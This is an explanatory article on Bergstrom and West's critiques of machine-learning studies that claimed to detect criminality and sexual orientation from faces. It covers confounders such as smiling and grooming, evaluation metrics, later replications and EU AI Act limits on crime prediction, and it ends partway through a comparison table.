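# Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West's case studies of flawed machine learning claims

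## Bergstrom and West's method and the 2016 criminal-face study

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, are professors at the University of Washington. Since 2017 they have taught a course, Calling Bullshit, on how to recognise and refute misleading claims based on numbers, and in 2020 they published a book of the same name. Two of their case studies come from machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The better known is about a paper by two engineering researchers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016), who reported that software could separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces with almost 90% accuracy. Bergstrom and West concluded that the software had mostly learned to detect smiles. The other is about a 2017 study of faces and sexual orientation. In both, they argue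 that a reader with no training in machine learning can find the flaw.

### The course and the book

In *Carl Bergstrom & Jevin West on Calling Bullshit*, the two told the podcast host Michael Garfield how they came to the subject. Bergstrom wrote a doctoral thesis on animal communication and deception, then spent a decade working on infectious diseases, and noticed that misinformation spread through the same social networks as disease. West grew up in a community where questioning its leaders was taboo, and was drawing students into "big data" while doubting some of the excitement about it.

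The course began as a joke. When West mentioned a plan to teach big data, Bergstrom replied that somebody would then have to teach a course calling bullshit on it, and West offered to teach that too (Joseph, 2023, *How's Your BS Detector?*). They started developing the course in 2015 because they were frustrated by how credulously scientific and popular outlets reported research (Bergstrom and West, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The university had no procedure for approving a course across two colleges, so they put the syllabus online in January 2017. It went viral, and the university agreed to a one-credit trial. All 160 places filled within a minute of registration opening, and the first class met on 29 March 2017 (University of Washington, 2017). The Calling Bullshit syllabus lists the criminal-face paper under the fifth lecture, on 26 April. By 2023 the book had sold about 100,000 copies.

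### Bullshit and the black box

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech meant to impress, by someone who does not care whether it is true. In *Calling Bullshit* (2020), Bergstrom and West extend the term to numbers and charts. They define it as any presentation, whether in words, statistics or graphics, used to persuade an audience by distracting, overwhelming or intimidating it, with a "blatant disregard" for whether the message is true or coherent and for what it actually tells the audience.

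Taken strictly, that definition excludes honest mistakes. Bergstrom and West say on the course website that they regard this as an open question, but that one can "call bullshit" on any falsehood, regardless of intent. Their critique of Wu and Zhang would apply even if the two researchers believed everything they wrote.

Bergstrom and West take the idea of the black box from the sociologist of science Bruno Latour. A black box is a piece of equipment or a technique that supports a scientific claim but that most readers cannot inspect. In their example, a friend says that cat owners earn more than dog owners. The remark is easy to dismiss on its own, but harder to dismiss if the friend produces a study reporting a significant difference from "an ANCOVA using log-transformed earnings data". Few people know what that means, and Bergstrom and West admit that they would have to look up the details.

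Bergstrom and West advise readers to ask where the pet owners came from instead of examining the ANCOVA. Suppose the researchers pooled people from New York City, where salaries are high and dogs are inconvenient to keep, with people from upstate New York, where salaries are lower and dogs are practical. Cat owners would then earn more on average, no matter how well the researchers ran the statistics.

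In Bergstrom and West's black box schema, data go in, a technical procedure runs, and results come out. The National Academies host slides about the course that add a last stage, in which someone interprets the results. A reader can check every stage except the procedure, asking whether the data are unbiased and relevant, whether the results are plausible, and whether they support the conclusion drawn from them. Joseph describes one classroom example, a study that gave rap stars half the life expectancy of country musicians. The data were the ages at which musicians had died, but rap dates from the 1970s, so hardly any rappers had yet had time to reach old age.

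The book's central claim is that "you usually don't have to open the analytic black box" to refute what comes out of it. Bergstrom told Times Higher Education that most of the trouble in papers comes from unrepresentative samples, or from treating a correlation as a cause. The word "usually" depends on how common such faults are, which he and West judge from experience, without a count. Their judgment is also open to the kind of selection problem they warn about, because people who examine only the data and the results will mostly find faults there. The method can still work on a particular paper, however common such faults are, because a conclusion fails if the data behind it are bad enough.

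### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one that distinguishes photographs of apples from photographs of pears, someone might collect fifty pictures of each and label every picture "apple" or "pear". These labelled pictures are the training data. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

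A good match on the training pictures proves little, because a program that merely stored the hundred pictures with their labels would score perfectly on them and be useless on a new one. *Cross-validation*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, describes this as overfitting. The program has learned accidents of the training examples, such as a scratch on the lens in picture 17, that do not recur in new ones. Researchers therefore test the program on pictures that were not used in training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the hundred pictures into ten groups of ten, train the program on nine groups and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each group has served once as the test. They report the average of the ten scores.

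Now suppose that the photographer put every apple on a white plate and every pear on a wooden table. The background is a confounder, something that differs between the categories along with the trait of interest and could explain the result instead. A program that responded only to the plate would get every picture right. Cross-validation would not catch this, because the held-back apples are on plates too. Testing the program on an apple on a table would reveal the problem. A person could also notice it by looking through the pictures before training, without knowing how the program works.

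Such a person would still miss other faults. According to scikit-learn's documentation, if researchers keep adjusting a program's settings until it does well on the test pictures, knowledge of the test leaks into the program and the score no longer measures how it will do on new cases. A reader could not detect this from the photographs. So although a confounder is a serious objection, a study may still be flawed even if the reader finds none.

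Two measures of success come up repeatedly, accuracy and AUC, short for "area under the curve". Accuracy is the share of items that the program classifies correctly, and it depends on the mix of items. With ninety apples and ten pears, a program that always answers "apple" is 90% accurate. AUC doesn't depend on the mix. It is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen apple as more apple-like than a randomly chosen pear, as Google's *Classification* explains for the case of spam and legitimate email. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The program that always answers "apple" gets 0.5 because it cannot rank any fruit above another, while the plate detector would get 1.

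### Wu and Zhang's study

The most notorious use of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, in criminology came from the nineteenth-century Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso. After studying the anatomy of hundreds of criminals, Lombroso argued that some people are born criminal, as throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that their jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears show it. The theory did not survive the first half of the twentieth century. *Criminal machine learning*, Bergstrom and West's online case study for Calling Bullshit, presents Wu and Zhang as reviving Lombroso's programme with better tools.

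Wu and Zhang posted their paper, *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, in November 2016, and later reissued it with a reply to critics at the front, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They write that they had expected to refute physiognomy, the idea that character shows in the face. They reasoned that if the idea were true, criminals and non-criminals should be among the easiest groups to tell apart, so a low success rate would refute it. A low success rate might do that, but a high one is much harder to interpret, because any other difference between the two sets of photographs could also produce it.

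Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair, scars or other markings. The non-criminal group consisted of 1,126 photos that a web-crawling program gathered from the internet. The men in it included waiters, construction workers, taxi drivers, estate agents, doctors and professors, and about half had university degrees. The criminal group consisted of 730 photos. The ministry of public security and several provincial departments had published 330 of them as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stress that all 730 were ordinary ID photos, not mugshots.

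Wu and Zhang list 235 men who had committed violent crimes and "the remaining 536" with convictions for non-violent ones, which makes 771 men in a group of 730. Perhaps some men belong in both categories, though "remaining" suggests otherwise, and Wu and Zhang give no explanation. A reader can find this discrepancy of 41 by simple addition, though it does not change the accuracy figures. The abstract also describes nearly half of the 1,856 men as convicted criminals, but the paper's own counts give 39%. The status of the 330 wanted suspects is unclear too, because a wanted suspect has not ordinarily been convicted of the crime in question.

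Before training, Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the background, and aligned the result to an 80 × 80 pixel square. They converted the pictures to greyscale and matched each one's distribution of light and dark to the average for the whole set. They also removed traces of image compression. These steps were meant to stop a classifier from exploiting differences in lighting, skin colour or camera.

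Wu and Zhang then trained four kinds of classifier. Three of them use measurements that software first extracts from the picture, and each was tried with four sets of measurements: the positions of landmarks such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose, two different numerical summaries of the image, and all three combined. The fourth classifier, a convolutional neural network, learns directly from the pixels. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each of the thirteen combinations.

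| Classifier | How it reaches an answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | Learns its own visual features from the pixels | 0.954 |
| Support vector machine | Finds the boundary that best separates the two groups | 0.930 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Goes by the labels of the most similar training faces | 0.884 |
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted measurements into a probability | 0.867 |

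The neural network did best on accuracy too, at 89.51%. A program that ignored the faces and always answered "non-criminal" would be right about 1,126 of the 1,856 men, or 60.7%. It would make 730 mistakes, compared with about 195 for the neural network. The accuracy figure therefore makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, particularly to a reader who has seen in the abstract that "nearly half" the men were criminals and assumes that guessing would score 50%. The improvement is still large, and the AUCs, which do not depend on the ratio of criminals to non-criminals, support the same conclusion. The classifiers had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, and Bergstrom and West do not dispute that.

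Wu and Zhang then identified three measurements around the eyes, nose and mouth whose averages differed between criminal and non-criminal faces. They considered their most important discovery to be a "law of normality", which held that non-criminal faces resembled one another more closely, on average, than criminal faces did. They concluded that their classifiers "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

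They also argued that software judges faces more fairly than people do. Human examiners are affected by mood, fatigue and prejudice, whereas a classifier, they wrote, has "no biases whatsoever" arising from past experience, race, religion, politics, gender or age. In Bergstrom and West's schema, this claim concerns only the box. A neural network does not get tired or hold political opinions, but this one had learned about criminals entirely from pictures that police forces had supplied, and about other men entirely from pictures that somebody had chosen to put on the internet.

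## What the criminal-face classifier was detecting

Bergstrom and West have two objections to treating the difference that Wu and Zhang's classifiers found as a sign of criminality. The two groups' photographs came from different kinds of sources, which affected the men's expressions, and the label "criminal" recorded a conviction, which is not the same as a crime.

### The smile

Wu and Zhang knew the jobs and education of the non-criminal men whose photos they took from the web. In their Calling Bullshit case study, Bergstrom and West infer from this that the photos came from company websites and professional profiles, where the man himself, or someone who wanted him to look good, would have chosen the picture. ID photos for wanted notices would not have been chosen to flatter. The non-criminals would therefore smile more often, and a classifier could separate the groups by expression alone.

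Wu and Zhang singled out three facial measurements: the curvature of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, which widens the angle.

| Measurement | Average, criminals | Average, non-criminals | Criminals compared with non-criminals | Effect of a smile |
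|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of upper lip | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger | Makes it smaller |
| Angle from nose to mouth corners | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller | Makes it larger |
| Distance between inner eye corners | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% smaller | Little or none |

Wu and Zhang give 23.4% for the lip and 19.6% for the mouth angle, but their averages show that they swapped the two. They had also rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the size of each gap. Standard deviations are more informative because they compare each gap with the ordinary variation among the men. The lip and mouth gaps are substantial, at roughly 0.65 and 0.7 standard deviations, and both are in the direction expected if the non-criminals were smiling. The gap for the eyes is under 0.2 standard deviations.

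Smiling does not explain the difference in the eye measurement, and Bergstrom and West do not claim that it does. The difference is not negligible. Wu and Zhang also compared the full spread of each measurement in the two groups, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The eyes scored 0.30, the lip 0.32 and the mouth 0.39. So something besides smiling probably separated the groups, though not necessarily criminality. The men may have differed in region or social class, for example, or the photographers may have stood at different distances, which changes the proportions of a face in a picture.

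The blended faces in the paper are further evidence that the classifier was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang averaged the faces in each group by two methods and wrote that the averages "appear hardly distinguishable". Bergstrom and West see a frown in both criminal averages and a smile in both non-criminal ones. They find the contrast even clearer in seven composite faces that represent subtypes, four criminal and three non-criminal. They concede that they could not be certain, since the paper reproduces only six of the original 1,856 photographs.

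In their reply, Wu and Zhang said that they had controlled for expressions such as smiling and sadness, but not for subtler differences, such as whether a face looked relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, even when prompted to look for them. They noticed only that the non-criminals looked somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang suggested that the disagreement might be cultural, which Bergstrom and West found an interesting alternative to their own reading. This explanation does little to support the original claim, however, because whether a man looks relaxed depends on the occasion, as smiling does, and not on the structure of his face.

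The reply also confirmed much of what Bergstrom and West had guessed about where the pictures came from. Organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites.

### The random-label and noise tests

Wu and Zhang complained that their critics had ignored the checks in the paper. In the main check, they labelled each face at random, as if by coin toss, and reran all the experiments. Average accuracy fell to 48%. They repeated this with three other sets of 1,500 ID photos, of Chinese women, white men and white women, and no classifier correctly identified more than 53% of the faces randomly labelled "positive". They argued that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two original sets could explain the jump from 48% to almost 90%.

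The test with random labels is a good answer to the charge of overfitting. If a program could have scored well by memorising chance details of individual photographs, it would also have scored well with random labels. But cross-validation had already made overfitting an unlikely explanation, and Bergstrom and West had never proposed it.

The test cannot rule out a confounder. Suppose that 80% of the non-criminals and 10% of the criminals smile, and that a program labels every smiling man "non-criminal" and every other man "criminal". It will be right about 901 of the 1,126 non-criminals and 657 of the 730 criminals, or 83.9% of all the men. If a coin toss then decides each man's true label, about half of the smilers and half of the others will be labeled "criminal", and the program's accuracy will drop to about 50%. A program that detected a real facial mark of criminality would show the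 same drop, because random labels are unrelated to any cue.

Wu and Zhang also considered the possibility that different cameras had left faint traces in the photos. To mask them, they added random noise. At the highest level, where the noise is visible, the neural network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. The accuracy of the classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks went from 79–84% to 77–79%. This is fair evidence that the classifiers did not depend mainly on camera traces. But noise does not move the corners of the mouth, which are among the landmarks, so even the landmark-only classifiers still had information about expression.

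Wu and Zhang also tested the classifiers on four casual photographs they took of each of ten male students in different surroundings. The classifications were consistent more than 83% of the time. Wu and Zhang do not report asking each student to smile in two of the photographs and keep a straight face in the other two, which would have directly tested Bergstrom and West's explanation.

### Conviction and crime

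Bergstrom and West also object that a defendant's face may influence whether a judge or jury convicts him, which would be a problem even if every man had worn the same expression. They cite research in which juries were more likely to find unattractive defendants guilty, and they point out that Chinese judges may have similar biases. A classifier trained on convictions could then learn which faces make conviction more likely. On this account, the software would have learned human prejudice from its labels, although Wu and Zhang had presented it as free of such prejudice.

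The best later evidence is *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, which studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. The defendants' mugshots all came from one sheriff's office, which photographs everyone against the same grey background. A neural network given only the mugshots predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model also given the charge, criminal record, age and gender. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of face-based scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. Jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent offences differed by only 4.8 points.

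To find out which features the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered mugshots to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail and asked volunteers to describe the difference. The volunteers named two features: a well-groomed look and a heavier, rounder face. Defendants with either feature were more likely to be released. Both patterns, along with the other main findings, held in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside until a journal accepted the paper.

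Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that the judges were making mistakes when they weighed defendants' appearance. The face-based score did predict which released defendants the police would arrest again, so the judges may have been reading some real risk from the face. But Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated that the link would have to be nearly twice as strong to justify the weight the judges gave to appearance. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police officers may react to faces too.

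These findings make Bergstrom and West's explanation more plausible, but they do not prove it for the Chinese photographs, because they concern pretrial detention in a North Carolina county rather than convictions in China. It is also uncertain whether grooming or face shape causes judges' decisions. In a laboratory experiment, people playing judges were more likely to jail a defendant when the researchers had made the face in the mugshot thinner or less well groomed. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on using AI for measurement in research, says both features survived validation but calls a generated hypothesis "only the beginning". No causal test on sitting judges appears to have followed.

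Wu and Zhang conceded that treating a court conviction as the truth about a person was "a serious oversight on our part", and that "criminality" belonged in quotation marks. They also apologised for being unable to control for the men's social and economic status, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they could. But they still argued that software would be more objective than a human judge if experts could make sure that the labels were free of bias.

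### The base-rate calculation

Wu and Zhang calculated that a man flagged by the classifier would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. Some press reports had mistaken the accuracy figure for this chance. The calculation assumed that the classifier detects 89% of criminals and wrongly flags 7% of other men, and it used China's crime rate, 0.36%, as the share of criminals in the population. Among 100,000 men, the classifier would flag 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 320 of the 7,295 men it flagged would therefore be criminals.

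The reasoning is sound, but one input looks mistaken. The 89% figure matches the classifier's overall accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flagged 7% of the non-criminals and was right about 89.5% of all the men, it must have detected about 84% of the criminals. That would change the answer only slightly, to 4.2%.

Wu and Zhang gave the result as one reason for opposing any practical use of their method. But the calculation also assumes that the classifier would make errors on the general public at the same rate as on their 1,856 photographs. If it was responding to where a photograph came from, there is no reason to expect the rates to match.

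### The same accuracy without any criminality

Outsiders cannot easily rerun the study, because a police department supplied 400 of the photographs in confidence. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, instead measured how well a program could do by telling one collection of photographs from another. They were responding to Wu and Zhang and to a 2020 paper by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, which reported 97% accuracy at separating police mugshots from pictures in ordinary face databases. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Hashemi and Hall's paper as retracted.

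Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from a US government collection and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. They reduced each picture to a record of the directions of its edges and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the pictures, with the mugshots labelled "criminal". The classifier was 95.86% accurate on the remaining 40%. They then tested it on 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET. They expected almost none of the people pictured to have a conviction, but the classifier labelled 63% of them criminals.

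So a classifier can do better on held-back photographs than Wu and Zhang's neural network did and still be useless on people outside the collection. The experiment does not show which cues their network used, and their clean-up of the pictures before training would have removed some of the easy ones. But the experiment undermines the 7% false-alarm rate in their calculation, because they had measured it only on men from the same collection. Neither they nor Hashemi and Hall tested their classifiers on an unrelated set of ordinary faces, which would have taken little effort.

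Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper of this kind in which all the images with a given label come from one source and each label has a different source. The rule would also catch errors far outside criminology. They give the example of a data set for recognising parents and children in which each pair of faces came from a single photograph. Other researchers found that comparing the colours of the two pictures worked better than several published methods of detecting kinship.

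*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) ran into the same problem. It used an AI image model to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal, and a classifier could tell the two versions apart with about 97% accuracy. When the researchers looked through the pictures, they found that the model had been adding mugshot backgrounds and police booking placards to the "criminal" versions. They changed the instructions to forbid this before producing the results they reported.

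### Could any such classifier work?

Bowyer and colleagues go further than Bergstrom and West and argue that no general criminality-from-face algorithm is possible. They imagine a programmer labeling five photographs of one person, taken before the person had ever thought of committing a crime, after planning it, after carrying it out, during the prison sentence and after release. Labeling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminal and look it, while changing the label partway through assumes that an intention, an act or a verdict alters the face. The label also depends on local law, since a marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state and not in the next.

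This argument is strong against a program that claims to recognise criminals as such, but weaker against a statistical association. Poverty, for instance, might affect both a person's appearance and the chance of arrest. Faces would then predict convictions slightly better than chance without anyone being born criminal. Bowyer and colleagues themselves mention a study in which people guessed who was a criminal from photographs that all came from one source, and their accuracy was low but better than chance.

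Bowyer and colleagues describe experiments that would be more convincing to readers who reject the argument from principle. A researcher could use identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or crop two similar-looking people from the same group photo, such as a sports team picture. An independent party would keep the test pictures and limit the number of attempts, so that nobody could adjust a program until it happened to score well.

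The group-photo design is better than the twin design because it removes most differences in camera and occasion while leaving differences in facial structure. Identical twins have nearly the same facial structure, so a classifier's failure to tell them apart would not be evidence against Lombroso, whose theory implies that both twins should look criminal. Both designs still use a criminal record as the label, so neither addresses the objection about convictions.

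### Tools that do not work

A criminal-face classifier that does not work can still harm the people it wrongly flags if a police force buys it. Bowyer and colleagues consider this the most serious danger of the research, and they give surveillance, predictive policing and the screening of job applicants as likely uses. In 2020 Harrisburg University advertised software that could supposedly identify criminals from a picture with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", as a way to help police prevent crime, and took the announcement down after an outcry. At the end of the Calling Bullshit case study, Bergstrom and West remark that nobody has to worry about the ethics of detecting "pre-crime" just yet. They are referring to the hard questions about punishing people for what they might do, which arise only if the prediction works.

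Authorities do use faulty prediction tools. The Dutch probation service ran an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that an offender would commit another crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. OxRec does not read faces, but it shows that officials can use a tool widely before anyone finds out how often it is wrong.

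The European Union has since banned some crime prediction. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. In Recital 42, the legislators appeal to the presumption of innocence and write that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour, reasoning that would apply even to a perfectly accurate classifier.

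A program that predicted crime from a face alone would very probably fall under the ban, though this is an inference. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of police predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, but do not discuss a comparable system based on faces. The Commission also reads the ban as concerning future offences. The ban might therefore not cover a tool meant only to recognise people with past convictions, which is what Wu and Zhang trained theirs to do, unless somebody used it to make predictions.

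The word "solely" leaves a larger gap, because police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight, but this article does not prohibit them. The Future of Privacy Forum lists other uses outside the ban, including predictions about places instead of people and systems used exclusively for national security. The ban covers private companies in some cases, for example when they act for the police or when the law requires a bank to screen customers for money laundering. It is less clear that the ban would stop an employer who independently decided to screen applicants' faces.

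The courts will have to settle such cases because the Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices.

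## The sexual orientation study and what its results could show

In September 2017 the *Economist* and the *Guardian* reported that software could distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University conducted the study, which a leading psychology journal had accepted after peer review. In Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), Bergstrom and West assumed that the photographs were suitable, that the software worked and that the results would replicate. They disputed only Wang and Kosinski's conclusions, the last stage of the black box schema.

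### What Wang and Kosinski did

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women from a US dating website. All were white, and half described themselves as gay and half as straight. Leuner (2019) rebuilt the program for a master's thesis, *A Replication Study*, and describes how the original worked. Wang and Kosinski began with VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It converts a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and used them to train a logistic regression, one of the simpler classifiers in Wu and Zhang's study, to predict orientation.

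Given one photograph of each person, the program had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs each, the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Wang and Kosinski called these figures "accuracy", but an AUC of 0.91 means that the program gives the gay man the higher score in 91% of pairs made up of one gay and one straight man, not that it labels 91% of men correctly. To label men one at a time, somebody has to choose a cut-off score. Suppose the scores of gay men and of straight men follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. Then the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.91 gives a *d* of 1.90. If half the men are gay, the best cut-off is midway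 between the averages, and the accuracy there is Φ(*d*/2), or about 83%. With one photograph, the same calculation gives 73% for men and 65% for women.

In their author note to *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang explain the pairs correctly in one place but confuse the two measures in another. Critics had objected that calling every man straight would be right about 93% of the time, since about 7% of men are gay. Kosinski and Wang agreed that this beats their model's "accuracy of 91%", but their own example shows that the model can do better than 93%. Among their 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 23 of the 30 highest-scoring men are gay. Labelling only those 30 "gay" would classify 946 men correctly, compared with 930 for calling everyone straight.

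### Could the software see what people cannot?

Bergstrom and West first dispute the conclusion that faces contain much more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive and interpret. They argue that the comparison between the program and people was unfair, because the program had been trained on thousands of labelled photographs while the people had no practice at the task. People are also notoriously bad at combining several clues to estimate a probability, which software does well.

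Bergstrom and West compare the task to blackjack. If a program learned the game from a camera above the table and then beat untrained players recruited online, it would be silly to conclude that the program can see marks on the backs of the cards. The players can read the cards but are making bad bets. Similarly, someone may notice a baseball cap, a clean-shaven chin and glasses without knowing how much weight to give each one, let alone all three together.

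This is a good answer to the claim that the cues are invisible, which Wang and Kosinski make when they call the differences "imperceptible to humans". Their list of differences includes eye makeup, necklines, smiles and baseball caps, all of which people can see. It is a weaker answer to the abstract's wording, because a player who sees the cards but misjudges the odds has failed to interpret them. Even so, the poor performance of untrained people is little evidence of what people can do. Wang and Kosinski could have given their judges a few hundred labelled photographs to practise on first.

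Software does sometimes find what specialists have missed. In *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. It identified the patient's sex with 86.5% accuracy, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. On 252 photographs from a separate eye hospital, accuracy fell to 78.6%, still far above chance.

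This evidence is stronger than Wang and Kosinski's in several ways. The researchers compared the network with specialists who examine retinas for a living, and they also tested it on pictures from a different source, the second hospital. People don't groom their retinas or choose a flattering angle for a retinal picture. The researchers also had a clue to where the information was, because the network did much worse when disease had damaged the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

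### The prenatal hormone theory

According to the prenatal hormone theory, gay men were exposed before birth to too little of the male hormones called androgens, and lesbians to too much. Because androgens also shape the face, the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. Wang and Kosinski reported this pattern and, in the version of their paper that Bergstrom and West read, said it gave the theory "strong support".

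Bergstrom and West doubt that the study established any difference in face shape. They would want three-dimensional measurements taken in a laboratory, but Wang and Kosinski inferred shape from flat photographs that people had chosen for a dating site. Wang and Kosinski also measured femininity indirectly. As *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* explains, they trained another network to tell men from women and used the probability it gave that a face was female as the face's femininity score. Makeup could raise that score without any difference in bone structure.

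Even a real difference in shape would have many possible causes. The same genes might affect both face and orientation, as might the environment after birth. Other people might treat someone differently because of their face, which might influence their orientation. Orientation might also affect the face, through diet and exercise. Bergstrom and West add that the test could have done little to weaken the hormone theory. If Wang and Kosinski had found no difference, the theory's supporters could have blamed the photographs or said that the hormones mainly affect behaviour.

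That last point is slightly overstated, since masculine gay men and feminine lesbians would have been hard to explain with the hormone theory. But a grooming explanation predicts the same pattern, so finding it gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Bergstrom and West use an invented study to illustrate the problem. In it, someone proposes that born-again Christians are filled with the light of the Holy Spirit, too faintly for people to notice. A neural network trained on Facebook photographs then identifies born-again Christians far better than chance, and their faces are indeed lit differently. Most readers would suppose that born-again Christians groom themselves, pose or take pictures differently from other people, rather than credit the Holy Spirit.

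In their note, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang say that they never designed the study to explore the theory and that their findings do not prove it. They now use the theory to support their findings instead, citing it "perhaps most importantly" as a reason to believe that the classifier detects real facial features. This argument has the same weakness, because the pattern would also appear if the classifier were detecting grooming.

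Bergstrom and West were also suspicious of the paper's composite faces, in which gay and straight people looked visibly different. Wang and Kosinski had made each composite from the 100 faces that the program rated most or least likely to be gay, and the face outlines from 500 such faces. These extreme examples may not look much like most gay or straight people. Bergstrom and West proposed a control in which the researchers would divide all the photographs into two pools at random, train the program to tell the pools apart, and make composites from the faces it classified with the most confidence. If the original differences were meaningful, they argued, the random composites should look nearly identical.

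The control is worth running, but its result would be hard to interpret. A program trained on random pools still scores faces by their appearance, so its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces might look quite different even though the pools do not. Researchers would need to check whether the gay and straight composites differ more than the random ones. Even then, the control could not separate the effects of face shape and grooming, for the same reason that Wu and Zhang's random labels could not rule out smiling as an explanation.

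### Testing the grooming explanation

Bergstrom and West thought it most likely that sexual orientation influences how people groom and present themselves, and that the program had learned to recognize those habits. They offered no data for this. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell provided relevant data in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, asking 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits.

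Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight ones, and young straight men had more facial hair than young gay men. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, if you guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and toss a coin if both or neither do, you will be right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on matters such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised this to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's network was right 71% of the time from one photograph. Differences in presentation are therefore enough to explain the result for women, though this doesn't prove that the network used them. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network was more accurate.

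Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming explains some of their results but deny that it explains all of them. VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, they argue, so it should ignore details that change from one picture to the next. The outline of the face alone also gave a score above 70% for men and above 60% for women. The program did about as well on Facebook photographs as on those from the dating site.

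Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to all of these points. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, had found that he could use VGG-Face's numbers to distinguish a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time, so the network does pick up temporary details. A low camera makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, which could alter the outline. People choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures posted by friends.

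Leuner tested several of these ideas in a replication with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. Balancing the gay and straight men for facial hair, or for glasses, barely changed the network's score. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation, although Leuner had excluded photographs taken at steep angles. Leuner also shrank each picture to 25 blocks of colour, which removed the shapes of the facial features. A classifier given only the blocks did as well as one given the positions of the facial landmarks.

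Leuner's data have a serious flaw of their own, which makes this result less damaging to Wang and Kosinski. Over 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two gay-only sites, and all those of straight people came from a third site. Bowyer and colleagues warn against almost exactly this. Leuner also didn't restrict the sample by race or country, so the colour blocks could reflect where each site's users lived.

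Dawei Wang (2022) avoided both problems in *Where Do We Come From?* by using photographs from a single US dating site, keeping only white users, and matching gay and straight people by age and number of pictures. Wang was then a doctoral student at Northwestern University and is not the Yilun Wang of the original study.

| What the classifier used | AUC, men | AUC, women | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
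| Whole face, one photo | 0.81 | 0.71 | Wang and Kosinski |
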